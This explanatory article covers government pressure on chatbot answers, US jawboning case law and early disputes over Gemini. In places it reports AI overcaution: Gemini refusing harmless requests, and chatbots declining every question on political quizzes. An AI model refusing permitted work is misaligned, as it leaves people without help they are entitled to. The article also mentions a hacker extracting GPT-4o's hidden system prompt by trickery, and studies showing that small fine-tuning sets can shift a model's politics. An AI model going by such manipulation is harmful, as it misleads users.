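# Government pressure on AI outputs in democracies: procurement rules and informal demands

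## How a chatbot's answers are set, and how a government can reach them

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of Missouri, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta demanding to know why chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) asked for the company's records on the training data, weighting and design behind the ranking, and cited a Missouri law against false advertising and other deceptive practices.

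Government pressure on AI outputs is the attempt by public officials to influence what AI systems tell their users. Officials in democracies set conditions on what they buy, open investigations, write letters, hold hearings and attack companies in public. Democracies seldom pass laws on what a chatbot may say about politics, and in the United States the First Amendment would rule out most such laws. The targets are products such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, each of which runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge collections of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI and Google each report more than 900 million monthly users, according to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), a study of how six such systems handle political questions.

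### The layers behind an answer

Several layers of earlier decisions determine how a chatbot replies to a request such as "rank the last five presidents", and no employee writes the reply itself. A company can intervene at any layer, but the layers differ greatly in how much a change costs, how fast it takes effect and whether anyone outside the company would notice.

The deepest layer is the training data. During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text, and whatever that text contains about each president, including praise and criticism, shapes the model's later answers. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared the stances in training data with the stances that models expressed on eight policy issues and found a correlation of 0.88. That correlation is strong, but it covers only eight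 issues and cannot establish causation. An experiment in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) comes closer to doing so. The researchers further trained copies of one small open model, Qwen3-8B, on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia of Elon Musk's company xAI. The original model and the Wikipedia copy shifted toward left-wing users' positions more readily than toward right-wing users' positions, while the Grokipedia copy shifted more readily toward right-wing users' positions.

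A developer is very unlikely to retrain a leading model from scratch just to move Trump up a list, because training is expensive and takes months. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of the models it released, out of roughly $5 billion in computing for research and development. Outsiders see little of this work. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave 13 developers a mean score of 41 out of 100 for openness, and training data was among the subjects on which they disclosed least.

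The next stage, post-training, turns a text predictor into an assistant. As Timoneda describes it, developers first show the model example prompts paired with good responses. Human raters then rank several answers to the same prompt, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind of answer that raters prefer. Whoever writes the raters' instructions must decide which questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion. At this stage a chatbot learns to rank presidents outright, hedge, or decline. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several reward signals also compete at this stage, and their relative weight shapes the model's behavior. OpenAI publishes the principles it aims for but not those weights. It shipped five major post-training updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year.

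Retraining a model can take very little data, and it can change the model's answers on subjects outside that data. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers in dry academic prose. The model's answers then leaned right on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. Training on left-leaning answers to the same questions had the opposite effect. A company that retrained a model to satisfy an official about one ranking might therefore also shift its answers on subjects that nobody had complained about.

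Steering is also imprecise in practice. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes an incident in July 2025 in which Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, the new version named low birth rates instead. Brookings thinks post-training is the most likely explanation for Grok's changed politics. It found that the chatbot had moved right on one political quiz but still came out as an "establishment liberal" on another.

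The quickest way to change a model's instructions is to edit the system prompt, the standing text that a provider puts before every user's message. One added line telling the model not to rank political figures could stop it from producing the presidents list that same evening. In April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the damage. Restoring the previous model then took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

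The effect of a system prompt is less clear. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, reports that its system prompt can make a "substantial difference" to political even-handedness but is not foolproof. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on pairs of politically opposed requests, with and without Anthropic's published neutrality instructions. With the instructions, consistency of tone rose from 39 to 51 percent, but consistency of helpfulness fell from 64 to 52 percent, so the average of the two barely changed.

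Anthropic's instructions are public. OpenAI kept ChatGPT's hidden, and Fortune (2025) reported in May that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the GPT-4o prompt by trickery and compared it with the version after the rollback. Anthropic adds its neutrality prompt on the Claude website but not when other software calls the model directly, so a researcher who tests the model that way is not testing what the public uses.

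Filters work outside the model, either blocking a request before the model receives it or altering the answer before it reaches the user. A provider can switch one on quickly. A user who gets a refusal can't tell whether it came from a filter, a prompt or training. One of the six chatbots in the test that Bailey cited declined to rank the presidents at all. When Brookings gave seven chatbots political quizzes, Gemini refused every question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the version before it, and the researchers could only infer that Anthropic had added safeguards.

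The last layer is web retrieval, in which the chatbot searches for current pages and builds its answer partly from them. If a user asks for a ranking of presidents, for example, the search might well return press coverage of the dispute over ranking presidents. Search is now routine for election questions. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that two of the company's models searched the web for 92 and 95 percent of more than 600 test questions about the midterms. *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) says that Google connects its Gemini app to official voting data and live results from the Associated Press. A provider can change its preferred sources at any time, but users can inspect this layer most easily because the answer usually includes links.

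A chatbot's sources do not fully determine its answers, though. In the Brookings test, Truth Search, the chatbot on Trump's platform Truth Social, cited only a handful of conservative outlets, but its answers still scored left of center on both quizzes.

Developers disclose only part of how a chatbot's answers are set. Timoneda concludes that an outside observer usually cannot tell which step produced a given answer. An official who objects to a ranking has the same difficulty, which helps explain why Bailey asked for documents about training data, weighting and design all at once.

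### The levers officials hold

| Lever | Who holds it | What it can cost a company | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase conditions | Government agencies, and the officials who write their buying rules | The contract, and later sales to government | Published rules and contract terms; the vendor's disclosures may stay with the buyer |
| Investigations | State attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission, other regulators | Legal fees, internal documents, possible penalties | A written demand, often private until one side releases it or goes to court |
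| Letters and hearings | Any legislator can write; committees can issue subpoenas | Executives' time, bad publicity, the prospect of a new law | Letters and transcripts, many of them public |
| Public threats | Any official with an audience | Customers, investors, and whatever the official does next | The statement itself, but not the phone calls that follow |
| Approvals | Bodies that grant licenses, clear mergers or vet suppliers | Access to a whole market | A formal decision, if one comes; delay leaves almost nothing |

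Purchase conditions are the most open of these methods. Executive Order 14319, which Trump signed in July 2025, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, guidance from the White House budget director (Vought, 2025), lets an agency ask a vendor about training, system prompts and filters, and end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

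An investigation can harm a company even if it never reaches court. Bailey asked Microsoft for "voluntary compliance". An attorney general can go further with a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents or answers before any lawsuit. According to Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago* (2026), NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, sued the Federal Trade Commission in February 2026 over information demands that it considers intrusive and baseless. The commission's chairman regards NewsGuard's ratings as biased against conservative outlets.

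Legislators can use their powers to expose pressure as well as to apply it. Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed 16 technology companies to learn whether the Biden administration had pushed them to censor lawful speech in AI products. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* notes that Jordan's inquiry rests on the complaint that chatbot makers had censored too much, while Missouri's rests on the opposite complaint, that they had not censored enough.

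The effect of public criticism is the hardest to determine. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology, and in November 2025 Anthropic published a report on its models' political neutrality. Fortune (2025) noted the political pressure surrounding the announcement, but also that Anthropic says it has trained its models for even-handedness since early 2024, well before Sacks had a government post. The timing is consistent with either a response to pressure or a project already under way.

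Approvals matter most in industries that cannot operate without them. In Senate testimony, the law professor Volokh (2025) cited Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who urged broadcasters to act against the comedian Jimmy Kimmel and reminded them that they hold government licenses. "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," Carr said. Chatbot makers need no broadcasting license, but they are vulnerable in other ways. Volokh quotes Justice Samuel Alito's list of weak points for internet platforms: a statutory immunity that Congress could withdraw, exposure to antitrust suits, and reliance on American diplomats in disputes with foreign regulators.

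Calvert (2026) reports in *Will the First Amendment Affect the Midterms?* that defense chief Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk to the national-security supply chain and moved to end its business with his department, and that Anthropic was contesting this in two lawsuits as of June 2026. The dispute was about the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, not how a chatbot describes a politician, but it could still show other AI companies what a supplier can lose.

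### What counts as jawboning

Jawboning now mostly means informal pressure by officials on a private company to change what it says or carries, without a binding legal order. Lakier (2026), in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, traces the word's political use to the early 1960s, when critics accused President Kennedy of jawboning steel companies after he raised the prospect of antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts to stop them raising prices.

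Volokh explains that an official who makes an informal demand may be trying to persuade, with the weight that office lends to an argument, or to coerce, with an open or implied threat. US law allows persuasion but forbids coercion as a means of suppressing speech. The two can look identical when the threat is unspoken. Volokh draws a comparison with labor law, where the Supreme Court has recognized that employees pick up hints from an employer that a disinterested listener would miss. A company under an official's authority may pick up similar hints.

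Calvert (2026), in *The JAWBONE Act*, stresses that anyone can read a statute restricting speech and that a company can promptly challenge it in court. With jawboning, there may be no text to challenge, and the company may appear to have changed course voluntarily.

The definition also excludes ordinary complaints about errors. A county clerk who tells a company that its chatbot gives the wrong registration deadline is pointing to a fact anyone can check, and has no power over the company. The ranking of presidents on antisemitism, by contrast, is a judgment, and Bailey's office could investigate the firms it wrote to.

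Some of these tools can serve as either binding requirements or informal pressure. A clause in a signed contract binds the vendor, and a civil investigative demand is a legal order, so neither is jawboning in itself. But officials are jawboning when they use the prospect of a contract or an investigation to get an answer that no rule requires.

### The case for official action, and the case against

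Officials have good reasons to care what chatbots tell people. The company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). A voter who relies on a wrong date may lose the chance to vote, which a later correction can't restore. Election offices have the right information, so it makes sense for them to speak up. A chatbot can also attribute an invented crime to a real person, a kind of harm that defamation law addressed long before computers. And a government that uses a model to summarize records or answer the public's questions needs it to be accurate, as any buyer would.

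There is also a democratic argument for some official pressure. Lakier, a critic of jawboning, accepts that some of it helps make powerful, profit-seeking media and technology companies answer to public concerns. The Knight Institute's *Jawboning and the First Amendment* likewise treats some of these efforts as a legitimate part of governing. Volokh gives the example of a security official who asks a newspaper to delay a story because it would endanger a source, which the editors may be glad to know. All these reasons are strongest where somebody can check the disputed fact or where the government is the customer, and much weaker where an official simply dislikes an opinion.

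Critics start with scale, because a developer who gives in to an official changes a model's answers for everyone who uses it. The change is also harder to detect than one an editor makes to a single newspaper, which readers can compare with others, because chatbot conversations are private and users cannot see what anyone else received. Timoneda describes control over a system's political behavior as control over a form of political speech, which a company can alter without notice or any outside check on its content. Government secrecy makes this worse. Lakier argues that officials can hide informal pressure far more easily than formal action, and that businesses frequently comply even when the pressure is far from overwhelming.

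FIRE's *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech* applies the argument to Missouri. The free-speech group concedes that no lawsuit followed Bailey's letters, but contends that every developer learned from them that a single politically sensitive answer could bring an investigation. FIRE has no doubt that the letter to OpenAI put considerable pressure on the company to revise its answers, but offers no evidence that OpenAI did so. It also notes that Bailey had represented Missouri in a lawsuit accusing the Biden administration of pressuring social-media companies in much the same way.

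## Informal censorship before chatbots: Bantam Books to Murthy v. Missouri, 1963 to 2024

In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), the Supreme Court decided Missouri's lawsuit against the Biden administration under a line of cases that began in 1963 with Bantam Books, a dispute over paperback books. Under those cases, officials may persuade but not coerce. That rule is fairly clear, but proving that a threat caused a particular act of suppression is much harder, and Missouri lost because it failed to prove this.

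### The Rhode Island book lists

In 1956 Rhode Island created a "commission to encourage morality in youth". Its powers were mostly to investigate and publicize rather than to regulate, according to *American Constitutionalism*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington. Its members reviewed books and magazines and voted on whether each was objectionable for readers under 18. The commission then wrote to the distributors.

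In *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court described how one recipient of the notices responded. Max Silverstein & Sons supplied most of the state with the paperbacks of four New York publishers, and had received at least 35 notices by the time the publishers sued. Each came on official stationery and asked Silverstein for his "cooperation" or thanked him for it in advance. Most also reminded him that the commission had a duty to recommend prosecuting people who sold obscene material, and told him that the local police had the list too. A revised wording, quoted by Reason, promised that "cooperative action" would remove the need to recommend prosecution. Silverstein stopped filling orders for the listed titles, sent staff to collect unsold copies from shops and returned them to the publishers. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what he had done.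 He testified that he complied to avoid going to court.

The commission could not ban a book, seize a copy or fine anyone. Rhode Island's highest court considered Silverstein free to ignore the notices because refusing would have broken no law. The US Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to one. Justice William Brennan wrote that "people do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats." The justices accepted the trial judge's findings that the notices intimidated distributors and that Silverstein had not complied voluntarily.

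The commission's lack of formal power made the scheme worse in one respect, because it bypassed the safeguards of a criminal trial. To convict a bookseller, a prosecutor had to prove at trial that a book was obscene. The U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that the commission gave publishers no hearing before it listed a title and that no court reviewed its choices. Rhode Island's attorney general conceded that several of the listed books were not legally obscene, so the state had used letters to stop the sale of books that it could not have suppressed through a prosecution.

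The commission pressured a distributor, who had little reason to fight over any one title, so the publishers had to sue over letters addressed to someone else. They could show what the letters had done because Silverstein testified about his motives and because notices were regularly followed by withdrawals and then police visits, which is better evidence than later plaintiffs have usually had.

### The NRA and New York's insurance regulator

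The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) concerned a regulator with far more power than the Rhode Island commission. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which oversees the state's insurers and banks. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun-rights group, offered its members insurance. Lockton administered it, and Chubb and Lloyd's of London underwrote it. In 2017 Vullo began investigating one of these products, Carry Guard, and found real violations. The policy covered intentional crimes, and the NRA had promoted it without the required New York license. Lockton and Chubb suspended it.

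According to the NRA's complaint, as summarized by the U.S. Supreme Court, Vullo then targeted the group's advocacy. In February 2018, less than two weeks after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, that killed 17 people, she met senior executives of Lloyd's. She told them that her department would be less interested in unrelated infractions if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed. Other organizations, including the New York State Bar Association, offered similar policies, according to the complaint. In April, Vullo wrote to the insurers and banks she regulated, encouraging them to review their ties with the NRA and the risk to their reputations. She and Governor Andrew Cuomo also publicly urged companies to follow those that had already cut ties with the group. Lockton, Chubb and Lloyd's later admitted breaking insurance law, paid multimillion-dollar fines and agreed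 not to provide NRA-endorsed insurance even where it was lawful.

All nine justices sided with the NRA. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that a plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that, in context, someone could reasonably understand as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Vullo argued that the insurance was illegal and that an insurance contract is a business relationship rather than speech, but neither argument defeated the NRA's claim. Vullo was free to criticize the NRA as harshly as she liked. A regulator can also punish genuine violations, but she can't offer to overlook some of them in return for help against a group whose views she dislikes. This rule applied whether Lloyd's took the proposal as a threat or as an inducement.

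The ruling came before any trial, so the justices had to assume that the NRA's allegations were true. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) emphasized that the group would still have to support them with evidence. Lockton's chairman privately told the NRA that the company was leaving for fear of losing its license in New York. But MetLife and other businesses were also cutting ties amid a public backlash over Parkland, so a jury would have had to decide how much the companies' decisions were due to fear of the regulator rather than of customers' reactions.

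The NRA's victory did not bring it damages from Vullo. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, had earlier held that she was immune even if she had violated the First Amendment, because the law was not clear enough at the time. The Supreme Court did not take up that question. In 2025 the Second Circuit dismissed the suit again, according to the references in the encyclopedia article *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

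### Telling a request from a threat

Sotomayor wrote approvingly of four factors that lower courts had developed from Bantam Books. Bloomberg Law's *NRA Ruling Doesn’t Clarify Boundaries of Official Censorship* lists them as the official's word choice and tone, their regulatory authority, whether the target perceived a threat, and, "perhaps most importantly", whether the official referred to adverse consequences. Judges weigh them together, considering what Oyez, a Supreme Court archive, calls the totality of the circumstances.

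An invented case shows how they work. A state health commissioner, whose department licenses pharmacies, objects to an article against fluoridated water in a magazine that a pharmacy chain sells. She could write a mild letter:

> Your stores carry a magazine whose March issue misstates the research on fluoride. I enclose two reviews of the evidence and would be glad to discuss them. What you sell is your decision, and my department will take no action either way.

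Or she could write a threatening one:

> I was disturbed to find your stores still carrying this magazine. Please confirm by Friday that you have removed it. My inspectors begin reviewing your licenses next month, and I hope to tell them that your company takes public health seriously.

The most obvious difference is the wording. In the mild letter the commissioner argues her case and leaves the choice to the chain, while in the other she gives an instruction and a deadline, which the "please" does little to soften. Brennan thought the Rhode Island notices were "phrased virtually as orders" despite their cooperative language.

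The regulator has the same authority in both letters. Authority alone can't settle the matter, or no regulator could ever criticize a company she supervises. But it affects how a reader understands everything else, including the second letter's mention of inspectors, which a county librarian wouldn't have.

Whether the chain perceived a threat depends on evidence from inside the chain. An email in which a manager writes "we can't risk the licenses" would help the magazine's publisher in court, while one that reads "she's right about the article" would hurt its case. The removal alone would prove little, because the chain might also have removed the magazine after the mild letter, persuaded by the two reviews.

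In the mild letter, the commissioner rules out consequences. In the threatening one, she never says that the chain will lose a license, but she mentions the inspections right next to the demand. The Supreme Court criticized the Second Circuit for considering the allegations against Vullo in isolation, and a judge who read each of the commissioner's sentences separately would make the same mistake.

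The case is harder if the threatening letter leaves out its last sentence. The chain would then have an order with a deadline from an official who controls its licenses, but the letter would not state what happens if the chain refuses. Judges could reasonably disagree about whether that is coercion. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes courts as having to draw "fine lines" between convincing and coercing, and much of the argument over the Biden administration's messages to social-media companies concerned messages of this middle kind.

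### Officials and platforms during the pandemic

Federal officials talked to the platforms constantly in those years. The most aggressive messages came from the White House, as Justice Amy Coney Barrett recounted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). From early 2021 Rob Flaherty, the director of digital strategy, and members of the COVID-19 team pressed Facebook about posts that discouraged vaccination. When Facebook left one up, Flaherty wrote that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection". Andy Slavitt, a pandemic adviser, told the company that the White House was "considering our options on what to do about it". Administration spokespeople publicly raised possible changes to antitrust law and to Section 230, the statute that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts. In July 2021 Surgeon General Vivek Murthy issued an advisory asking platforms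 to redesign their recommendation algorithms and penalize repeat offenders, and the next day President Biden said the platforms were "killing people".

Health and security agencies mostly behaved differently. Facebook made the first contact with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), asking in early 2020 for reliable information to post. The CDC later flagged examples of misinformation, and platforms often asked it to check particular claims. The FBI warned companies about false voting information and foreign influence campaigns. Shortly before the 2020 election, it also warned them that Russia might leak hacked material. Until mid-2022, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) passed on other people's reports of election misinformation, usually adding that it would take no action, favorable or unfavorable, based on a platform's decision.

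Missouri and Louisiana sued dozens of officials and agencies in May 2022. Five social-media users joined them that August: three doctors who had questioned lockdowns and mandates, the owner of a news website and a healthcare activist. On July 4, 2023, a federal judge in Louisiana granted a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case continues. The order barred many of the officials from "urging, encouraging, pressuring, or inducing in any manner" the removal of protected speech, so it covered polite requests as well as threats.

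The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court above that judge, narrowed the order. It dropped the State Department and an infectious-disease institute from the order and prohibited the remaining officials only from acting to "coerce or significantly encourage" the suppression of protected posts. The court defined coercion as hinting at some punishment for refusal, and significant encouragement as active, meaningful control over the company's decision. It thought that the FBI and the White House, acting with the Surgeon General's office, had probably done both, while the CDC and CISA had encouraged the platforms without coercing them. The narrower order still covered every platform and every topic. The Supreme Court suspended it and agreed to hear the case.

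### Why the plaintiffs lost

On June 26, 2024, the justices voted six to three to throw out the injunction, without deciding whether any official had violated the First Amendment. They held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which in federal court requires showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. Howe's *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation* highlights Justice Barrett's complaint that there was no "concrete link" between the plaintiffs' injuries and what officials had done.

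The design of the lawsuit made that link hard to show. The plaintiffs were suing the government over posts that platforms had taken down, and they wanted an order about future conduct rather than money for past harm. Barrett therefore required them to show a substantial risk that, in the near future, at least one platform would restrict at least one plaintiff's speech in response to at least one official they had sued.

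Justice Barrett first considered the plaintiffs' past injuries. For each claim, she required evidence that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic before that platform suppressed a plaintiff's post on it. Neither lower court had made such a finding about any single post. The Fifth Circuit had reasoned in general terms that officials ran a pressure campaign, that platforms suppressed the disfavored views, and that fear of the government probably explained the platforms' decisions at least in part.

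Barrett rejected that reasoning mainly because the platforms had been removing such posts on their own. Facebook was deleting false claims about COVID cures in January 2020, a year before Biden took office, and it announced a broader policy in early February 2021, before Biden's staff began contacting it. The companies kept using their own judgment after the contacts started. They consulted outside experts, and several times they told White House officials that a post the officials had flagged broke no rule. Barrett accepted that the government had played a role in at least some moderation decisions, but not in all of them.

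She also distrusted the trial judge's factual findings, on which the appeals court had relied. The judge had written, for instance, that Twitter created a "streamlined process for censorship requests" after the White House bombarded it with them. In the underlying emails, an official had asked Twitter to remove an account impersonating Biden's granddaughter, and Twitter had pointed him to a portal for reporting similar problems.

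Most of the plaintiffs' own stories then fell apart on dates and details:

- The two states relied on Facebook's treatment of a Louisiana legislator's post about children and vaccines, but never said when it happened. Without a date, nobody could tell whether it came before or after the CDC's advice.
- Platforms had first restricted each of the three doctors in 2020, before the relevant contacts. One complained about LinkedIn, and the plaintiffs had no evidence that the White House ever communicated with LinkedIn.
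- Jim Hoft, who ran the website The Gateway Pundit, blamed the FBI's warnings about hacked material for Twitter's action against a post about Hunter Biden. Twitter had applied its rule against sharing intimate images without consent, and the post was his brother's.

Jill Hines, the activist, who helped run a Louisiana group that opposed mask and vaccine mandates, had the best case. In April 2021 a White House official suggested that Facebook stop recommending groups with a record of vaccine misinformation, and in July Facebook deleted one of Hines's groups. But Facebook had told the White House that it had already removed all health groups from its recommendations, and deleting a group is different from not recommending it. Hines had a stronger link to the CDC, which had warned Facebook about unsubstantiated claims of vaccine side effects. Just over a year after that warning, Facebook restricted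 Hines for sharing an article about heart inflammation in vaccinated teenagers. The CDC had never named that condition, though it belonged to the same category. Barrett counted "one or two potentially viable links", but weighed against them the fact that Facebook had begun limiting the reach of Hines's pages in October 2020, before the White House had contacted the company.

Even assuming Hines had shown past harm, she still had to show that it was likely to recur. Most of the White House's contacts with the platforms dated from 2021, and they had become rare by the time she sued in August 2022. The CDC had stopped meeting with the platforms in March 2022. The FBI was still in touch with them about elections, but only Hoft wanted to post about elections. He could only guess that the FBI would flag his subject, press a platform about it, and be part of the reason the platform removed his post.

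The plaintiffs replied that the past pressure was still harming them because platforms had kept the rules they adopted under it. "That may be true," Barrett wrote, but an order against officials would not make Facebook drop a rule it was free to keep. Facebook was still restricting Hines's posts in the spring of 2023, while the White House was closing down its COVID team. Under this reasoning, if officials press a company hard, get a new rule and then stop, the people affected by the rule may be unable to get an injunction.

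The plaintiffs also claimed a right to hear what other people would have posted. Barrett called this theory "startlingly broad" because it would let any user sue over the censorship of anyone else. A listener needs a specific connection to the speaker. In an older case, professors had such a connection because they had invited a foreign scholar whom the government kept out of the country.

Barrett noted that in a suit for compensation, the decisive question would be what caused the past injuries. The NRA had sued for damages, so it did not have to predict what Vullo would do next.

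### Alito's dissent

Justice Samuel Alito's dissent, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, focused on Hines, Facebook and the officials at the White House and the Surgeon General's office. He linked the events more closely than Barrett did. On the day Biden accused platforms of killing people, Facebook asked Murthy's office what the White House expected of it. Facebook staff warned internally that explaining the company's rules without changing them would bring "protracted and increasing acrimony". One pointed to the "bigger fish we have to fry" with the administration, such as a dispute with Europe over data transfers in which Facebook depended on American diplomats. In August Facebook tightened its COVID rules.

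Alito had even more direct evidence from Facebook, which had for a time removed posts suggesting that the virus came from a laboratory. An executive later explained that the company did so "because we were under pressure from the administration and others to do more". This quotation and the internal emails came from a report by the House Judiciary Committee, which had used its subpoena power. The committee published notes of the White House's phone calls only after the trial judge had issued the injunction.

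Alito compared Hines with the states that had challenged a citizenship question on the US census. Those states only had to show that some households would predictably fail to respond because of the question, not which ones. Alito thought it just as predictable that a company under threat would tighten its rules, and that the rules would then affect a user like Hines. He also denied that the danger had passed by 2022, since the White House had set no expiration date on its threats.

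Barrett answered that the census case rested on data showing that noncitizens responded less often when a survey asked about citizenship. She saw no comparable evidence separating Facebook's own motives from the government's influence. She added that several of Alito's links involved injuries Hines had never claimed, and that judges should not have to search a record of more than 26,000 pages for a plaintiff's case.

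Alito is more persuasive about Facebook's rules. An executive's admission and a series of anxious internal emails are good evidence that government pressure influenced company policy, even though "others" were pressing too. Barrett is more persuasive about Hines's individual posts, many of which Facebook might well have restricted anyway. Both can be right, because a government can change a company's rules without any one user being able to prove that the change led to a particular post being restricted.

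### The undecided question

In a footnote, the majority declined to say whether the Fifth Circuit had used the correct test for holding the government responsible for a private company's decision. FIRE therefore says the Court sidestepped the First Amendment question. In *Supreme Court Ruling on Social Media Affirms the First Amendment* (2024), Free Press says the decision supports the government's responsibility to protect people from online misinformation, which goes further than the majority's holding.

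On the merits, the government's lawyers called the emails' references to consequences fleeting and general, and defended the officials' right to speak out on matters of public concern. Alito applied factors from Vullo and found coercion, reasoning that the officials had enormous power over Facebook, wrote as if they expected obedience, and got apologies and new rules in return. He added that the term "bully pulpit" suits a president's speeches better than private emails that came out only through a lawsuit and a subpoena.

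The majority did not decide whether those emails were persuasion or coercion. It therefore left open whether hints from several officials, over many months, can add up to a single threat when none would be enough alone, and whether "significant encouragement" can violate the First Amendment when nobody has threatened anything. The case went back to the lower courts and ended in a settlement in 2026, without a Supreme Court ruling on the emails.

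## The first official pressure on chatbot answers, 2024 to spring 2025

The first well-known disputes between officials and chatbot companies came in February 2024, while Murthy was before the Supreme Court, which ruled four months later. By March 2025 an Indian minister, several US senators, a group of state election officials and a congressional committee had all taken up AI products with the companies that make them. Only the election officials, who had complained about a plain factual error, heard from a company exactly what it had changed.

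### Gemini's images of people

At the start of February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini app. Users soon found that it got history badly wrong. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) describes images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and an apparent refusal to draw white people. The pictures went viral, and Google stopped the app from generating any images of people on February 22, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

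Raghavan (2024), the executive in charge of Google's search and advertising businesses, explained the failure the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He blamed two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning did not account for requests where a range was obviously wrong, such as people in a particular historical setting. This would explain the Vikings. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests as if they were sensitive, which would explain the refusals. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse images of any group. He promised extensive testing before the feature returned, but did not explain why testing before the launch had missed the problem.

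Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, went further in a note to staff that NPR (2024) reviewed. He wrote that some of Gemini's responses had "offended our users and shown bias", called this "completely unacceptable", and promised structural changes and more testing.

Officials played little visible part in the correction. Raghavan thanked users for their feedback and mentioned no government. Jim Jordan, the House Judiciary chairman, publicly demanded information about Gemini on March 2, more than a week after Google had withdrawn the feature. Three Republican senators, Cynthia Lummis, Mike Lee and J.D. Vance, did not write to Pichai until June 3, and their letter thanked Google for its "swift responses" on the images (Office of Senator Lummis, 2024). The official demands came too late to have caused the pause, and public ridicule is enough to explain it, though Google may have acted quickly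 partly because it expected hearings.

The senators tried to widen the dispute from pictures that Google admitted were false to how the company trains its models in general. Their letter also covered Gemini's written answers, including one in which it declined to acknowledge that Hamas is a designated terrorist organization and another in which it would not say whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler's atrocities had done more harm. They complained that Google had not publicly explained these answers and asked whether it would commit to "prioritizing factual accuracy over ideological viewpoints" when training future models. Three senators can't compel a reply, and their letter contained no threat.

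Gemini's pictures became the standard example of "woke AI", partly because anyone, whatever their politics, could see that a Black George Washington was inaccurate. Google had also conceded the bias. Mediaite's *Jim Jordan Vows To Get To The Bottom Of 'Woke' Google AI* reproduces posts in which Jordan and his committee were already calling Gemini "woke". Senator Eric Schmitt later challenged a Google executive about the Washington image and cited a Hoover Institution study as evidence that the bias had persisted after the fix, according to the caption of Getty Images' *Senator Schmitt challenges Google executive about Black George Washington in Gemini*. The exchange took place at a Senate hearing on jawboning by the Biden administration. Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" used the same episode to justify its conditions.

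The episode is weaker evidence about political answers than its fame suggests. The feature ran on Imagen 2, an image model, and Raghavan stressed that it was separate from Google's underlying AI models and from Search. A crude setting for drawing groups of people doesn't show how a chatbot will describe a tax bill. But critics were right on the more basic point that Google had chosen whom its pictures should show, that users did not know about this choice, and that the company evidently did not understand its effects until people outside it posted the results.

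### India and the question about Modi

On February 23, the day of Raghavan's post, Gemini got Google into trouble with a government that had much more power to act. A journalist, Arnab Ray, had posted screenshots of its reply to the question "Is Modi a fascist?" Gemini answered that the Indian prime minister had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist" (Mukherji, *Google AI's answer on whether Modi is 'fascist' sparks outrage in India*). It said these experts pointed to the ruling party's Hindu nationalism, its suppression of critics and its violence toward religious minorities (Nover, *A warning from India*). When Ray asked the same question about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky, Gemini gave no clear answer.

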